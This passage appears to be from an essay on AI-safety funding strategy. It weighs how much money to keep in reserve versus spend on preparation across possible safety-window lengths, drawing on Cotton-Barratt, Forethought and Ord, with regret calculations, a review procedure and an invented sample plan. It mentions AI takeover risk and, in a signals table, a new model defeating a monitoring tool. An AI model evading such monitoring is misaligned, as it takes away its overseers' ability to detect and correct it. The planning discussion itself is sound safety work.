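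His second model assumes that work today attracts more work tomorrow. The field grows exponentially, so a 1 percent boost now is still a 1 percent boost whenever AI arrives. What matters then is how much work people have already done, h, because a unit is a larger boost to a smaller field:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median for the last ratio was 3, giving 0.66, so work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that there was a weak case for more work on early scenarios.

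The case is weak partly because the five estimates of r(L)/r(S) ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, the lowest estimate would make early work less than half as valuable as later work, and the highest would make it ten times as valuable.

These models estimate when AI arrives, not how long the safety window lasts, so the factor of three doesn't belong in the invented case. The reasoning partly carries over, because other people will also get less done in a short window, which makes each unit that works there count for more. Suppose the three window lengths are again equally likely, and other people's work comes to 50 units if the window lasts three months and 500 if it lasts 12 or 36. With the logarithm, the best reserve then falls from 50 to five.

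The difference between short and long windows is probably smaller than the difference between early and late AI, because work done before the window opens counts towards the total whether the window is short or long. Only the work inside the window differs. A funder using this argument should therefore estimate both what others will have finished when the window opens and what they could do afterwards.

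Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid early scenarios for fear of looking silly. If someone prepares for an event with a 1 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the chance will seem afterwards to have been practically zero. Funders who prepare for a three-month window run the same risk, since that window usually won't occur.

### Different advice for researchers and funders

Eleven years later, the research group Forethought questioned whether early scenarios deserve the extra weight. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares the leverage people would have if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage here means how much good people could do if a given date were the right one, regardless of how likely that date is.

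The new element is how well the future would go without an AI takeover, because preventing a takeover does more good if that future is better. Two contributors to the note estimated the value of that future as a fraction of the best achievable. One gave 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other gave 0.044 and 0.068. They agreed fairly closely on the ratio, with 2035 worth about 30 to 50 percent more than 2027, and both put 2045 well below 2035. An early date raises the risk that a handful of people seize power, while a late one makes an authoritarian government more likely to lead in AI.

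Someone should therefore concentrate on a 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30 to 50 percent more in it than in a 2035 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well be able to do this. Funders probably can't, because a short timeline leaves too little time to start projects and train people who could use tens of billions of dollars. In a later scenario, funders might be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research while humans can still control them. For work on making the future better once takeover has been avoided, Forethought tentatively favours the longest timelines.

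Forethought's note finds a pattern similar to Cotton-Barratt's pair of results, with direct work doing best in early scenarios and resources that can grow doing best in later ones. Forethought describes the note as rough, and its contributors say they could easily have put 2027 ahead if they had made the estimates on another day.

Funders have the most trouble turning money into work in the cases where work is scarcest. According to the note, later AI is also likely to advance more gradually, so a funder who follows its advice would be planning for longer windows as well as later ones. This would justify a larger reserve, although the link between a late start and a long window is uncertain, as Kokotajlo's doubts suggest.

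### A portfolio that nobody holds alone

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues against picking any single date. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 percent range of three to 100 years. He thinks it would be a mistake to plan only for the most likely case. On Kokotajlo's figures, for example, top-expert AI is most likely to arrive in the next US presidential term, but the chance of that is only 35 percent. Planning for that term alone would ignore a 28 percent chance that such AI comes sooner, as well as all the later cases.

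Ord would give early scenarios somewhat more weight than their probability, because people will be least prepared for them. But he worries that people who work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on short timelines, while governments do far too little to prepare for them. He once thought it was too late to write another book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book would keep 80 percent of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time.

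Readers disagreed about whether the field is hedging properly. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should focus on short timelines, partly because such work usually stays useful if AI comes later, whereas work designed for a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. Another disputes Ord's claim that the field is hedging well against early AI, complaining that researchers working on problems other than alignment hardly ever ask how to solve them if time is short, and that too few people are trying to gain more time.

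Based on the first comment, a funder can check whether each project would finish in a short window. In the invented case, every unit of preparation is worth the same in all three windows. But a real project that finishes only if the window is long helps only when the reserve is already doing well, so it offers no protection against a short window.

In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord imagined a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or only after ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early, and should start on earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes late. Different people can do the two jobs. Ord wants somebody to prepare for each plausible period, with individuals specialising in whatever they are well placed to do.

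Funders also have reason to divide the work because they all draw on the same researchers and computing power. Suppose two funders each have 100 units, but the field can still absorb only five units a month in total. The best combined reserve is still 50, as it was for one funder. If each follows the rule alone and holds 50, half of the combined 100 is useful only in the 36-month window, and together they lose 3.3 units on average. If q were 60 percent, they would lose 13.3. It would be better if the funder that makes decisions faster held the reserve and the other spent on preparation.

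### Expected value and regret

All of this assumes that the funder has probabilities for the possible window lengths. A funder who trusts no such probabilities could use minimax regret instead. Regret is the gap between what the funder achieved and what it could have achieved had it known the window's length. For each possible reserve, the funder finds the largest regret across the window lengths, then chooses the reserve with the smallest such regret.

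| Reserve | Regret, 3 months | 12 months | 36 months | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 18 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 62 | 22.8 | 4.8 | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| 100 | 38 | 20 | 0 | 38 |

In the invented case, that reserve is 62. If the three lengths are equally likely, it gives an average total of 54.2, less than one unit below the best average. So a funder who can't settle on probabilities may not lose much by using this method.

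Minimax regret can do badly when the probabilities are lopsided. If the chances are 70 percent for three months, 28 percent for 12 and 2 percent for 36, the best reserve is five units, which gives a total of 43 in every window. Minimax regret still gives a reserve of 62, because it doesn't account for how unlikely the longest window is, and the average total drops to about 34. Including a window length in the list can change the reserve a lot. Without the 36-month window, the method gives a reserve of 32.

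A more cautious funder might choose the reserve that makes the worst outcome as good as possible. That reserve is five units, which guarantees an outcome of at least 43. This choice lowers the average outcome by 12 units if the lengths are equally likely, but it may suit a funder who believes that everything could be lost in a short window.

Ord lists minimising regret among the common mistakes in planning for AI, though he means avoiding the feeling of regret, not the formal method. People imagine spending five years on a project that AI suddenly makes pointless, so they choose something safer and much less useful. Even if this risk halves a project's expected value, the project can still be the right choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the safer one.

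Expected value seems the better starting point when a funder has even rough probabilities, with the logarithm added if the funder supplies a large share of the work. Minimax regret is more useful as a check. If it gives a very different reserve, the funder should identify which window causes the difference and reconsider the probability assigned to it.

### A procedure

1. List several possible window lengths, including one that nobody recognises in time, and give each a probability. Ask several people separately, since an average can hide the fact that they disagree about what counts as the window.
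2. Subtract the lags from each length and multiply by k to find how much money people could absorb. Leave out whatever other funders are likely to supply.
3. Estimate q for each preparation. For slow projects, multiply by the chance of finishing in time. An item that would keep 60 percent of its value and has an 80 percent chance of being ready counts as 48 percent.
4. Fund the preparations with the highest q first. With the three lengths equally likely, an item above 67 percent is a better use of money than all but the first five units of reserve. An item between 33 and 67 percent is better only than reserve beyond 50 units, and one below 33 percent isn't worth funding.
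5. Repeat the calculation with the logarithm and with minimax regret, and find out why if the answers differ a lot.
6. Set the next review date, and write down which signals would justify moving money before then.

Fixed review dates help keep a funder from overreacting to swings in opinion. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why many experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already swinging back. A funder that reacted to a scare by spending 45 of its 50 reserve units on preparation would lose 12 units on average if the old probabilities were right, and it couldn't get the money back. Reviewing the budget every three months, and earlier only in response to a signal on the list, would avoid most such mistakes.

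| Signal | What it changes | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of AI research speed comes sooner than the last | Short windows become likelier | Move reserve into preparations that people can finish quickly |
| A binding speed limit on AI development takes effect | Long windows become likelier | Hold more in reserve |
| A drill takes a month longer than planned | The usable window shrinks | Fix the cause, or hold one month's spending less |
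| A new model defeats a monitoring tool | q falls for that tool | Repair it, or stop funding it |
| Another funder announces a large reserve | Less capacity is left to absorb money | Move reserve into preparation |

### A sample plan

The plan below divides the invented case's 100 units, assuming the three window lengths are equally likely. Its costs and effects are also invented. The first three items improve work inside the window, and all three are worth buying when the length is unknown. Cutting the lags by a month or raising k by one adds three units to the average total, and making in-window work 10 percent more productive adds 3.5. The funder could therefore give up as much as 7.5 units of ordinary preparation for either of the first two improvements and almost nine for the third.

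| Part of the plan | Units | Assumed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drills, and a named person with authority to declare the window open and spend money | 4 | Cuts the lags from two months to one |
| Standby contract for computing power | 5 | Raises k from five to six |
| Training for people who will supervise AI researchers, and test papers for checking AI reviewers | 5 | Makes in-window work 10 percent more productive |
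| Emergency plans and standard contracts for evaluators | 2 | Keeps 80 percent of its value |
| Draft legislation and relationships with legislators' staff | 4 | Keeps 60 percent |
| Basic monitoring and evaluation tools | 6 | Keeps 50 percent |
| Training for new safety specialists | 8 | Keeps 40 percent |
| Reserve | 66 | Worth 1.1 per unit that people absorb |

People can now absorb 12 units in a three-month window and 66 in a 12-month window, so the best reserve rises to 66 even though the funder has also bought better preparation. The total is 23.4 units in the three-month window and 82.8 in each of the other two, for an average of 63, compared with 55 for the simple split.

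Only the first 12 units of the reserve could be spent in a three-month window, so they should be ready on the first day. The funder approves them in advance for computing power under the standby contract and for researchers who have already agreed to come. The funder can keep the other 54 in cash and shares of chip companies, and release about six units a month as people show that they can use them.

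Some of the two units for plans and contracts should go towards getting each company to commit a stated share of its AI labour to safety work during the window. Cotra found that such commitments were missing. Securing one would cost a funder little compared with buying the same labour later, though the company might not keep it.

This plan does slightly worse than the simple split in the three-month window. A funder who is most worried about that case could move another 20 units from the reserve to preparation that keeps 40 percent of its value. This would raise the total to 31.4 in the three-month window and lower it to 68.8 in the longer ones.

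### Signs that the mix is wrong

The reserve is too large if the people responsible for it can't say how they would spend the next month's share, or if they and other funders plan to hire the same researchers. It may be too small if good proposals for work inside the window keep arriving after the funder has promised all its money to projects that can't stop.

A funder can test a preparation budget by writing down what each item would contribute in a three-month, a 12-month and a 36-month window. If almost every item helps only at the same window length, the funder has bet on that length, whatever probabilities it assigned to the three. Slow projects deserve particular suspicion because several of them may depend on the window staying open for years.

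If the estimated probabilities of different window lengths have changed a lot over several reviews but the funder hasn't moved any money, nobody is using the estimates. If the funder moves money at every review, it is probably reacting to small changes that make little difference to the average total, and paying each time for projects that it stops halfway.
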